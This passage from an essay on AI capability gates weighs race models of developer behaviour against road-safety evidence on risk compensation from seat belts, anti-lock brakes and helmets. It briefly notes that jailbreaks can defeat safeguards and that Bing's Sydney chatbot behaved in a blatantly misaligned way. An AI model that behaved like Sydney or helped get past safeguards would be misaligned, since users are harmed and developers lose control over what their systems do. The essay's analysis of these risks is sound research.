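Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, list several ways that people who decide on releases can overestimate safety. A safeguard may look effective until someone finds a jailbreak, or work on current systems but fail on stronger ones. It may also cover only some of the danger. In their hypothetical example, which resembles a capability gate, a model that has learned not to advise on using viruses for bioterrorism might still advise on other pathogens without the decision-makers realising.

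### Is there any restraint to lose?

The main objection to Trammell's model came from a reader who doubted that AI developers were holding back at all. If every developer is already moving as fast as it can, safety work cannot lead it to move faster, so the work simply reduces risk. The reader thought a future with real restraint was possible, and that safety work done now might weaken that restraint. But in that future the greatest danger might be the one developer that thought the risk far lower than everyone else did. Much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risk is, so it could do good even if developers respond by adding more risk than the work removes.

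Trammell largely accepted this. In 2024, he thought safety concerns were holding developers back very little, because even the best systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expected this to change if a system offered enormous benefits but also posed a large risk, since a developer would then have strong reasons both to want more capability and to refrain. He also agreed that work that only measures danger, such as testing a model for hazardous abilities, belongs in a separate category. It corrects the developer's beliefs but doesn't make the system safer to release.

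The objection limits the model of developer behavior to particular times and products, because a company may hold back one AI system while selling another as fast as it can. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the kind of restraint the model requires, whatever the company was doing with its other products.

Another reader argued that developers and safety researchers have similar preferences but disagree about the facts, chiefly how dangerous the systems are. Trammell still believed that their preferences differed somewhat but conceded that the disagreement about facts could matter more. If it does, good evidence about a gate's weaknesses might restrain a developer more than appeals to its conscience would.

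Trammell offers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a possible recent example. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it more reliable and less offensive. That may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is plausible, but Trammell presents no evidence of what those companies would have released without RLHF. RLHF also made the models more useful, which would have encouraged wider release even if nobody had worried about safety.

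Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to make its Bing chatbot, Sydney, less blatantly misaligned, but they suggest that its failure to do so may have been good for the world. Sydney's behaviour alerted many people to the problem without doing much harm, whereas a better-behaved version might have reassured them about later systems on which RLHF would not work.

### Assumptions that matter for a gate

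In the model, the developer responds to safety work at once. In practice there is usually a lag, and the safety work lowers risk until the developer expands. Trammell gives this as one reason why measured safety improvements tend to show a net benefit, and also as a reason to distrust short studies. If releases don't speed up in the month after a safety paper is published, that is only weak evidence that the paper won't speed them up later. Claude Fable 5 had no such lag, because its classifiers and its public release arrived together.

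In Trammell's model, outsiders do the safety work, whereas companies mostly build their own gates. A company that builds a gate in order to release a product planned the two together, so it isn't reacting to somebody else's safety work. Trammell's reasoning still applies if outside research makes gates cheaper to build. But outside research could also lead the company to do less safety research itself. Trammell calls this crowding out and leaves it aside to isolate the effect on *C*, so the model omits any safety lost that way.

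The assumption of a single catastrophe is a bigger simplification. If hackers misuse a gated model, the developer can look at what happened, tighten the classifier and try again. Repeated small failures may correct the developer's overconfidence before a large one occurs. This doesn't help if the developer has published the weights or if the first failure is catastrophic.

Finally, the developer in the model has good reason to fear the catastrophe because it would lose everything. But most harm from a gated model would fall on other people. Guest and colleagues show that this can lead to what they call the "dangerous valley", even without any misjudgement.

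Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society as a whole, and that a disaster would mean a loss of 50 for the developer and 1,000 for society. The developer gains from releasing when the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent, but society gains only when it is below 2 per cent. The valley is the range between these two thresholds, where the developer gains from a release and society loses.

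If a gate cuts the chance of disaster from 30 to 10 per cent, the developer goes ahead with a release it would otherwise have abandoned, and society's expected loss is 80. If the gate cuts the chance to 1 per cent instead, society's expected gain is 10. If the chance was only 15 per cent before the gate, the developer would have released anyway, so cutting it to 10 per cent reduces society's expected loss from 130 to 80.

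Guest and colleagues point out that regulators and the public can also be drawn into the valley, since they have a say in releases. The same problem can arise when a developer decides whether to start training a model that could do damage before release.

### What a race does to caution

Rivals give a developer another reason to accept risk. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team also has a degree of enmity *e*, which ranges from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

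When no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety slightly improves its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. The price is an added risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n* in a race of *n* teams. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

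with *s* at most 1. For two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two rivals' enmity drops to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk vanishes. If instead the two bitter rivals know their own skill, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble.

In this model, it always helps to reduce how much safety precautions lower a team's score. Halving the loss from full precautions has the same effect as doubling *µ*, and it cuts the chance of disaster for the two bitter rivals from 50 per cent to zero. This is the opposite of Trammell's result because Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of the prize, so a team can use better safety to win more safely but not to build something bigger.

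In a working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, companies choose both how well their systems perform and how much risk to accept. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a safety breakthrough lets all of them get the same performance at lower risk. They then push performance further to beat each other, which can use up the entire safety gain.

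A safety breakthrough can raise or lower risk, depending on how close a company is to the performance boundary, where getting more out of the system is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary cannot trade the extra safety for performance, so the breakthrough reduces risk. Companies far from the boundary can make that trade, so small safety improvements may achieve nothing until they add up to enough to bring every company to the boundary. Oddly, this implies that safety research may do the most good among companies that care least about safety, since they are already at the boundary.

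This agrees with Trammell so far, but the two differ on whether the offset is likely to exceed 100 per cent. Trammell expects that to be typical if *k* is positive and the developer is far from its limit, while Modeling Cooperation calls it highly unlikely in practice. It occurs in their model only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner. Trammell's survival curve meets the first condition by construction.

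The disagreement about gates depends partly on what the developer expands. A good classifier may keep working well as the number of customers grows, so a large offset is easier to imagine in that case. It's harder to see how a gate designed for one model would work for much stronger ones.

### Rivals who are ahead, behind or hostile

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) studies two states racing to deploy a risky technology such as an AI weapon. Each state learns more over time. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one it understands better, or wait. A disaster harms both states and is worse than losing the race.

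In one worked case with fairly low enmity between two states, both always use the most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader waits as well, and if its rival catches up, both use the weaker version. Reducing the danger from just over 20 per cent to just under 17 would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster, because both states would stop holding back. Below 17 per cent, both already use the most powerful version every time, so any further safety improvement lowers the overall risk.

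The more hostile the states are to each other, the riskier the technology must be before either holds back. In this model, enmity never reduces the overall risk and often raises it. But it also makes safety improvements more likely to help, because hostile states would have used the powerful version even without them. These results assume that the states settle on the safest stable outcome, which real adversaries may not do.

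The draft also finds that a state which is behind, but still has a decent chance of winning, may take the greatest risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from real people. Participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making at a company, but the results suggest that the same gate could affect two companies differently, and that a company trying to catch up might be quicker to treat a gate as permission.

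In the extreme case, developers race without any restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hits winners and losers alike, so it cancels out when a developer compares moving first with letting a rival do so. Every developer deploys as if the risk were not there, however large it is. A gate could therefore do little to encourage deployment, and a gate that worked would lower the risk of a release that was coming anyway.

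### More firms, cheaper computing and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms raises both the share that goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe if someone reaches AGI.

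In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' policy school, quotes Dziuda explaining that a firm that quits will still suffer any catastrophe the others cause, so it may as well try to win.

In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below this critical number. According to the school's account, more resources can lower the risk when there are few firms, because each can invest in safety as well as speed. The model covers resources in general and does not include capability gates. But a gate that uses few resources might have a similar effect if it frees up staff and computing power, and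 a firm in a crowded race would be more likely to put them into speed.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors always mean more danger. Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, a year before co-writing the AGI model. In the earlier model, players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold that would destroy them all. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. The number of rivals is therefore a poor predictor of how a developer will respond to a gate, since changing the rules of the game can reverse the result.

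*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives a clearer condition for the case where computing power becomes cheaper. In its model, firms split their computing between performance and safety. The outcome depends on three numbers: *α*, how strongly safety responds to the computing used for it; *β*, the same for performance; and *θ*, how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a firm doubles its computing for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2 to the power (*α* − *θβ*), so they improve only if *α* is greater than *θβ*.

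With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, the threshold is *θ* = 1. Doubling everything improves the odds by about 19 per cent if *θ* is 0.5, but worsens them by 29 per cent if *θ* is 2. Between identical firms, cheaper computing makes the world safer when *θ* is below *α*/*β* and more dangerous above it. For a gate, *θ* is high if each new generation of models is much harder to guard than the last.

Jensen and colleagues also allow firms to disagree about how easy safety is to achieve. A firm that believes it is easy sees less need to invest in it, so subsidizing that firm typically improves overall safety less than giving the same subsidy to a much more worried competitor. A reputation for having solved safety easily could therefore be a warning sign.

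### Faster progress in safety

All these models treat an early release as more dangerous than a late one, or leave timing out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the value of a month's delay. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Waiting gives researchers time to learn how to make later systems safer, but it also means another month of living with the current ones. If people learn nothing in that month, delay can add to the risk. An earlier release therefore adds the most risk when people would have used the delay to learn how to make later systems safer.

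In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on speed, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 per cent. If the labs keep racing but each devotes 25 per cent of its computing to safety, up from 5 per cent, the chance falls only to about 54 per cent. Safety work reduces the danger in the model, but each lab still has as much to gain from speed. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism rather than estimate the real risk.

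Better safety might also persuade developers to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose systems advance while a safety threshold also rises. The further the leading system is above the threshold, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race when this danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can advance only as fast as the threshold rises. At levels in between, either can happen.

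Two kinds of safety improvement have opposite effects on the firms in this model. If the threshold rises faster, firms are more inclined to keep pace with it, probably because they give up less growth by waiting for safety. If each step beyond the threshold becomes less dangerous, they are more inclined to race. A gate that only limits the damage from an unsafe model would therefore encourage racing. Helping defenders patch their systems sooner, so that a more capable model becomes safe to release, would be closer to raising the threshold faster.

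## Weigh the evidence from road safety

Economists and engineers have studied risk compensation on roads for longer than anywhere else, so the first real estimates of how much riskier behavior offsets a safety gain come from road safety. The best studies put the offset close to zero for seat belts. For anti-lock brakes, one experiment found that crashes did not fall. A capability gate could resemble either, depending on who notices it and what they can gain from it.

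### Peltzman and his critics

The modern debate began with rules that the US government imposed on carmakers in the mid to late 1960s to reduce deaths and serious injuries in crashes. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, new cars had to have seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel.

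The economist Sam Peltzman argued that a driver whose car has become safer can trade some of that safety for what he called "driving intensity", for example by going faster. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Lester Lave and W. E. Weber and credits Peltzman with developing it more fully.

Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, related the national death rate to economic and other trends, and asked whether deaths after the new safety rules were lower than those trends implied. He reported signs that drivers were taking more risks. His most confident conclusion, quoted at the head of a chapter in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". On his account, extra deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car, who gained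 nothing from its safety features, fully offset any lives saved inside it.

The weak point is the forecast of what would have happened in the early 1970s without the rules. Nobody could observe that, so the conclusion depends on which years and variables go into the calculation. National totals also mix new cars with older cars and motorcycles that the rules did not cover, so a boom in motorcycling, for instance, could hide lives that the rules had saved.

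In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) contrasted Peltzman's conclusion with several studies that found substantially fewer deaths among car occupants. Those studies alone could not refute Peltzman, because he thought the offsetting deaths happened outside the car. Testing his claim required checking whether the safer cars killed more pedestrians.

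*Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) came closer to that test. It used detailed records of about 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and adjusted for each vehicle's type, age and the rules it had to meet. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per mile. They also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's argument predicts more. The paper estimated that the standards saved about 37,000 lives in total. People who drive newer cars may differ from people who drive older ones in ways the records don't show, but the difference would have to be very large for riskier driving to have cancelled out the benefit of the standards.

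The argument was still going in 1984, when Graham and Garber wrote in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* that many researchers believed the standards had failed to save lives. By 2019, Rojas Castro and colleagues described Peltzman's results as proven wrong. That is fair to say of the claim of a full offset, but too harsh on the underlying idea, which researchers have since tested with better data.

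### Seat belts

American states began requiring seat belts at different times, starting in December 1984, which allows a much cleaner comparison than a single national series. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) collected data on belt use and road deaths for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belted drivers take more risks, deaths should rise among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

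When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use went with fewer occupant deaths. A simple comparison between states seems to support Peltzman, because death rates both inside and outside cars were higher where more people wore belts, but people also buckle up more where the roads are dangerous.

They then used the laws to predict belt use. The timing of a law depended mostly on politics, such as whether a state's legislature had room on its agenda, so the laws changed belt use for reasons other than rising danger. By this estimate, a 1 per cent rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 0.13 per cent and had no significant effect on deaths outside the car.

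A finding of no significant effect is still compatible with a modest one. If we take the central estimate for occupants and the top of the 95 per cent range for everyone else, extra deaths outside cars would offset between about a fifth and two-fifths of the lives saved inside them, depending on the version of the model. The data therefore rule out a full offset of this kind fairly comfortably, but they don't show that drivers didn't respond at all.

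The laws saved fewer lives than the government expected, but Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to how its road-safety agency measured belt use. The agency relied on drivers in fatal crashes instead of drivers observed at the roadside. It predicted that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. Calculating the offset from those figures would give 46 to 73 per cent, but that would treat the whole gap as a change in driver behaviour. If an AI gate prevents less harm than its developer forecast, the forecast may likewise have been wrong, and it would be a mistake to blame users without evidence of what they did.

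Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the 2003 results and extended the data to 2019. The strictest laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, cut occupant deaths by about 5 per cent in the first year and nearly 9 per cent after four or more years, with no rise in deaths outside the car. If drivers had gradually learned to take more risks because belts protected them, the benefit should have shrunk. Growing compliance with the laws could have masked some of that decline, but it could not have hidden extra deaths among pedestrians.

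A few results do link strict laws to more deaths outside the car. In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, the increase was about 9 per cent, which they could not explain. Anderson and colleagues found that this result was no longer statistically significant with data from a longer period. But when they gave more populous states more weight, switching from weak to strict enforcement was associated with more such deaths in three of the four versions of their analysis.

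Evans reviewed earlier evidence in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, including a test-track study in which drivers chose about the same speed with and without a belt. His estimate for belt laws implies an offset between 10 per cent and minus 20 per cent, where a negative figure means people drove more carefully. The later studies give little reason to move far from that range.

### Anti-lock brakes

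Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep a car's wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer and the car generally stops sooner, especially on a wet road. Evans quotes a prediction made in the 1930s, long before ABS existed, that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns how quickly the car can stop and leaves the same relative margin as before.

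Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested this idea by randomly assigning taxi drivers in Munich to cabs with or without ABS. Random assignment prevents reckless or cautious drivers from choosing their equipment, which makes this one of the best designs in the field. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports accident data from 1981 to 1983 and a study of the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes would help in certain conditions.

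A German engineer had predicted that fitting ABS to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. In Munich, taxis with ABS crashed about as often as taxis without it, so the offset was about 100 per cent when measured by the number of crashes.

But the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were of a different kind from those it prevented, and less severe. Evans concluded that the brakes probably reduced total harm by less than engineers expected, so the offset was partial. A count of AI misuse incidents could mislead in the same way if a gate prevented a few disastrous attacks while wider use added many trivial ones.

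Other studies show drivers trading the safety gain for speed or closer following. Issues in Science and Technology's *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* describes a track test in which drivers practised with ABS on wet surfaces and then chose their own speed. They drove slightly faster, and their emergency stopping distance was the same as with ordinary brakes. Researchers also observed 213 taxi drivers on their way to an airport. Those with ABS followed the car ahead significantly more closely.

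Taxi drivers may gain more than most people from saving a few minutes, so evidence from ordinary motorists is useful too. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) compared seven General Motors models that had ABS as standard in 1992 but didn't offer it in 1991. Buyers of the 1992 cars got the brakes whether or not they wanted them, which makes self-selection less of a problem. Evans, who worked for General Motors, used police records from five states and adjusted for other differences between the two model years.

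| Type of crash | Compared with | Change with ABS (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road | Crashes on dry roads | −10% (± 3) |
| Hitting a pedestrian | All other crashes | −22% (± 11) |
| Rolling over | All other crashes | +39% (± 16) |
| Hitting the car ahead on a wet road | Side impacts | −32% (± 8) |
| A following car hitting the ABS car on a wet road | Side impacts | +30% (± 14) |

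Some of these changes could occur without drivers behaving any differently. For example, a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less room to stop. The extra rollovers might come from faster driving or from wheels that keep their grip when a frightened driver swerves, and we cannot tell which from crash records. The figures are also relative, so a lower share of wet-road crashes could reflect more crashes on dry roads.

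Evans cites Canadian insurance data in which cars with ABS had 9 per cent fewer claims, but the average claim was 10 per cent larger. The total cost of claims therefore hardly changed (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.001).

A study of fatal crashes in the same review found that ABS raised the risk to people inside the car and lowered it for other road users, a shift Peltzman did not expect. If drivers were compensating, they were taking the extra risk mainly themselves. This is much less worrying than a response that kills pedestrians, and someone judging an AI release should also ask who bears any added risk.

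### Airbags, stability control and the problem of who buys

Researchers can rarely assign safety equipment at random. When drivers choose it themselves, a link between safer cars and riskier driving may exist only because riskier drivers tend to buy safer cars.

*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies of airbags that reached opposite conclusions. In 1995, Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found that drivers of cars with airbags drove more aggressively and put others at greater risk. In 2003, Hoffer returned to the question with Harless. They attributed the apparent effect to differences between the drivers who had acquired airbags and those who hadn't, and found no evidence that airbags changed how anyone drove.

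The bias can run either way. German insurers found that cars with ABS crashed more often than similar cars without it, and Evans mentions that riskier drivers may have been keener to buy ABS. But cautious drivers may also pay extra for safety equipment, which would make it look more effective than it is and hide any compensation.

Electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, seems to have a better record than ABS. It appears to have reduced most types of accident, except those involving pedestrians, cyclists and animals. One possible reason for the difference is that drivers can feel and practise the shorter stops that ABS allows, but they don't notice stability control until the car starts to slide.

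Berlemann and Matthes (2013) found in a large set of German accident data that both systems reduce the damage when another driver causes an accident. This benefit to other people is an argument for requiring the systems by law, since buyers may ignore it. The finding does not show whether drivers compensate, because it covers only the damage once an accident has happened, and a bolder driver might have more accidents.

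Vertlib and colleagues looked for compensation across Israel by matching every speeding ticket the police recorded in 2018 with the safety systems on 2.6 million cars, grouped into 6,318 models. The systems warn drivers who drift out of their lane, get too close to the car ahead or approach a pedestrian. Models with one of these systems had roughly 11 to 14 per cent more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars, the distance they travelled and the category of car.

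Vertlib and colleagues then added parking tickets to their analysis as a sign that a model's drivers tend to break rules. The link between safety systems and speeding disappeared for models without parking tickets and grew stronger as parking tickets increased. They interpret this to mean that drivers already prone to violations were compensating for the safety systems. If that is right, an average can hide a large response among a few people, who may do most of the harm. The average customer's behaviour under a capability gate would then be a poor guide to that of the most reckless customers.

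The evidence for that interpretation is thin, though. The data are grouped by car model, so they cannot show whether the person who parked illegally also drove too fast. A popular model collects more tickets of both kinds because more of them are on the road, which probably explains much of the high correlation (0.91) between the two. The analysis also did not control for a car's age or engine power, and newer cars with warning systems may be faster. One year of data cannot show whether the same drivers sped up after getting the equipment, and speeding tickets do not measure deaths. The study is a reasonable warning that some groups may respond more than others, but it does not estimate the offset.

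### When drivers respond more

The contrast between belts and brakes suggests that drivers' response to a safety measure depends on what the measure does. Better brakes reduce the chance of a crash, which makes it easier to drive fast or follow closely. A seat belt only makes a crash less deadly. Evans argues that people respond much more to the chance of a bad outcome than to how bad it would be. He compares this to speeding, where the prospect of a 20-dollar fine restrains drivers more than the link between speed and death does. A fatal crash is so unlikely on any one trip that making it survivable hardly changes how a person drives.

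His exception is a car packed with dynamite that would explode at the slightest impact. Its driver would be extremely careful because death would have become a real possibility.

An experiment by Evans and Herman is an unusually direct test of how drivers respond to a better car. Drivers waited at a junction on private roads and chose the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The researchers could switch the waiting car between strong and weak acceleration. The stronger setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps. Drivers therefore offset 74 per cent of the extra margin, though the experiment did not measure crashes.

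Drivers responded less to studded tyres. Swedish drivers who had them took a bend faster than drivers without them, but not fast enough to use up the extra grip, so they were still less likely to skid.

The potential gain also matters, which may be why economists have found especially strong signs of compensation among NASCAR drivers (Sobel and Nesbit 2007; Pope and Tollison 2010). By Evans's figures, drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the rate per mile of ordinary motorists. Evans doubts that the same process governs normal driving. Someone going home from work has little to gain by arriving three minutes earlier, and may not be in a hurry.

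An AI company about to release its strongest model is more like the racing driver. It has direct rivals, and a release brings in revenue immediately. For the company, a gate is also more like better brakes than a seat belt, because it makes an incident less likely and so makes it easier to do what the company already wanted to do. These parallels suggest that seat-belt studies understate how strongly a developer might respond, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the response, because an AI release differs from a race in almost every other way.

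### Does the measure have to be visible?

Evans claims that no safety change invisible to road users has ever produced a measurable response from them. His example is the beams that carmakers put inside doors to protect people in side impacts. Most drivers don't know the beams are there, so they have no reason to drive differently. On this view, a company could limit risk compensation by not advertising its safeguards.

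The claim is plausible but partly true by definition, because drivers cannot deliberately respond to something they haven't noticed. It also depends on what researchers have managed to measure, and a small response to a hidden beam would be very hard to detect. Drivers may notice an effect without knowing its cause. For example, a car with better suspension feels steadier at high speed even to a driver who doesn't know about the improvement.

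People seem to respond more to a safety measure when they can feel that it has made the risky behaviour itself easier or safer. Knowing the measure is there isn't enough, since seat belts produced little response even though everyone knows whether they are wearing one.

Drivers also react to danger they can feel. Road deaths fell substantially when Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, although both countries had expected more accidents. In one study, truck drivers who followed another truck for 11 hours a day left longer gaps as they grew tired.

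The most troubling case is a measure that is easy to see but does little. In a study that Evans describes, Herms (1972) counted accidents over five years at 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings. Drivers hit 177 people at the painted crossings, killing 18, and 31 at the unpainted ones, killing 3. More people used the painted crossings, but each pedestrian was still about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers any more careful. Painted crossings may also have attracted people who were slower or less alert, which a count of pedestrians would not show.

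If Evans is right, the offset exceeded 100 per cent because the paint gave little protection to begin with. An advertised AI safeguard poses the same danger when customers trust it more than its performance justifies. For example, a gate that blocks virology questions would do harm if a hospital, reassured by its label, let the model change patient records unsupervised.

The company that builds a gate knows about it even if no customer does. The company also knows the test results and decides when to release the model. Advertising the gate less might therefore make customers more careful, but it would not slow the release. It would also make the gate harder for outsiders to check.

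A visible measure can also help people take risks by giving them information. Some traffic lights in Israel blinked green for two or three seconds before turning yellow, so that drivers would have time to stop. Hakkert and Mahalel (1978) concluded that crashes increased. Evans suspects that drivers used the warning to try to get through before the red light, and that some then changed their minds and braked in front of the car behind.

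### What road studies can miss

A road study that finds no response may have ended too early, because of the lags that Trammell describes. New safety rules usually apply to new cars, so it takes years for most drivers to experience the change, and longer for carmakers and governments to react to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device cuts deaths by 20 per cent at first, and drivers' response shrinks that reduction by 2 percentage points each year. After two years the reduction is still 16 per cent, so drivers have offset only a fifth of the original benefit, but after ten years they have offset all of it.

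The length of the lag depends on how quickly people can learn what the measure allows. Drivers in the ABS track test needed only some practice. But people rarely crash, so they have little chance to learn how airbags protect them, and a response to airbags might take far longer or never come. The seat-belt evidence is therefore stronger than most, because Anderson and colleagues had an average of about 30 years of data after a state's first law. An early study of AI gates would cover a much shorter period.

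Even the long seat-belt studies can miss some responses to belts. Cohen and Einav measured deaths per mile, so their results would not show whether belts encouraged people to drive more. In their data, deaths per mile fell between 1983 and 1997, but total deaths stayed roughly constant because Americans drove more. Nothing suggests that belts caused the extra driving. But a gate is most likely to change exposure, the equivalent of miles driven, and the best road studies leave out that effect by measuring deaths per mile.

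Some evidence suggests that safety equipment can lead people to drive more. Vertlib and colleagues cite a study in which older drivers drove many more hours and longer distances after they began using a collision-warning system. The extra driving may well have been good for them, since people who feel able to drive can see friends and reach a doctor. But because they drove more, a fall in crashes per mile would overstate the fall in total crashes.

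Governments can respond to safer cars too. Cohen and Einav adjusted for each state's speed limits and found that limits of 70 miles per hour or more were associated with about 9 per cent more deaths per mile among occupants and 19 per cent more among people outside cars. If a state had raised its limit because belts made driving safer, the adjustment would have removed the effect of that response from the results. They give no sign that any state did so. A study that compared AI gates while holding release policy fixed would have the same problem.

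Comparing states also misses any change that happened everywhere at once. If belts had slowly made all Americans more tolerant of fast driving, states with and without a belt law would have changed together, so comparing them would not have revealed the effect. A comparison between AI companies would fail in the same way if one company's gate led all of its rivals to release sooner.

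## Weigh the evidence from helmets and HIV prevention

Seat-belt studies mostly infer how people drove from who died. Bicycle-helmet researchers have tried to observe behaviour directly, and researchers studying PrEP, the drugs that prevent HIV infection, have tracked both behaviour and infections. In both fields, people have used the fear of risk compensation to argue against the protection. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) notes that campaigners have cited this fear to oppose helmet laws and to call for their repeal.

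### How much room drivers leave

A helmet might affect drivers' behaviour as well as the cyclist's. Walker (2007) tested this in *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* by riding 320 kilometres around Salisbury and Bristol with a hidden distance sensor, sometimes wearing a helmet. Across 2,355 overtaking vehicles, drivers passed about 8.5 centimetres closer on average when he wore it. The odds that a pass would be among the closest quarter rather than the farthest quarter were also about 40 per cent higher with the helmet. A bus and a lorry hit him during the study, both while he was wearing it.

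Walker offered two explanations. Drivers may believe that a helmet makes a collision less serious, in which case they are compensating by putting someone else at greater risk. Or they may assume that a cyclist with a helmet is experienced and won't swerve. Walker could not settle the matter with his data, but drivers clearly respond to appearance for reasons other than protection, since they gave him 14 centimetres more room when he wore a long wig and looked like a woman from behind.

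Olivier and Walter (2013) reanalysed the same data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*. After adjusting for vehicle size, city and the bicycle's distance from the kerb, they still found a 5.8-centimetre difference in passing distance. Because most vehicles had passed at a comfortable distance, they also counted those that came within one metre, a common safety limit. These made up 5.2 per cent of passes with the helmet and 4.1 per cent without it, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

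The title of their paper claims more than this result supports. Only 109 vehicles came within a metre, and the 95 per cent range for the helmet's effect runs from 24 per cent lower odds of such a close pass to 68 per cent higher. The effect was significant when a close pass was defined as one within 1.5 or 2 metres. Olivier and Walter also wrongly argued that Walker's very large sample made a false positive more likely. A large sample makes it easier to detect a real difference too small to matter, but it doesn't produce more false positives.

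Walker and a co-author replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019). They calculated that wearing a helmet reduced passing distances overall by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and argued that this could matter if near misses and collisions lie on a continuum, which remains unproven. In the re-analysis, the clearest difference was among vehicles that passed more than two metres away, and two collisions are too few to compare.

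Walker also knew when he was wearing the helmet. In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen suggest that he might unconsciously have moved his head more without it, as if about to turn, which could have led drivers to give him more room. They admit this is speculation. Drivers probably did give one man in two English cities slightly less room when he wore a helmet, but nobody knows whether that put him in more danger.

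### A helmet in the laboratory

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) reports a later experiment that led to a bolder claim. The researchers told 80 people that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study, but the tracker was a sham, mounted at random on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen. Each press earned pretend money, but the balloon could burst at any point and wipe out that round's earnings.

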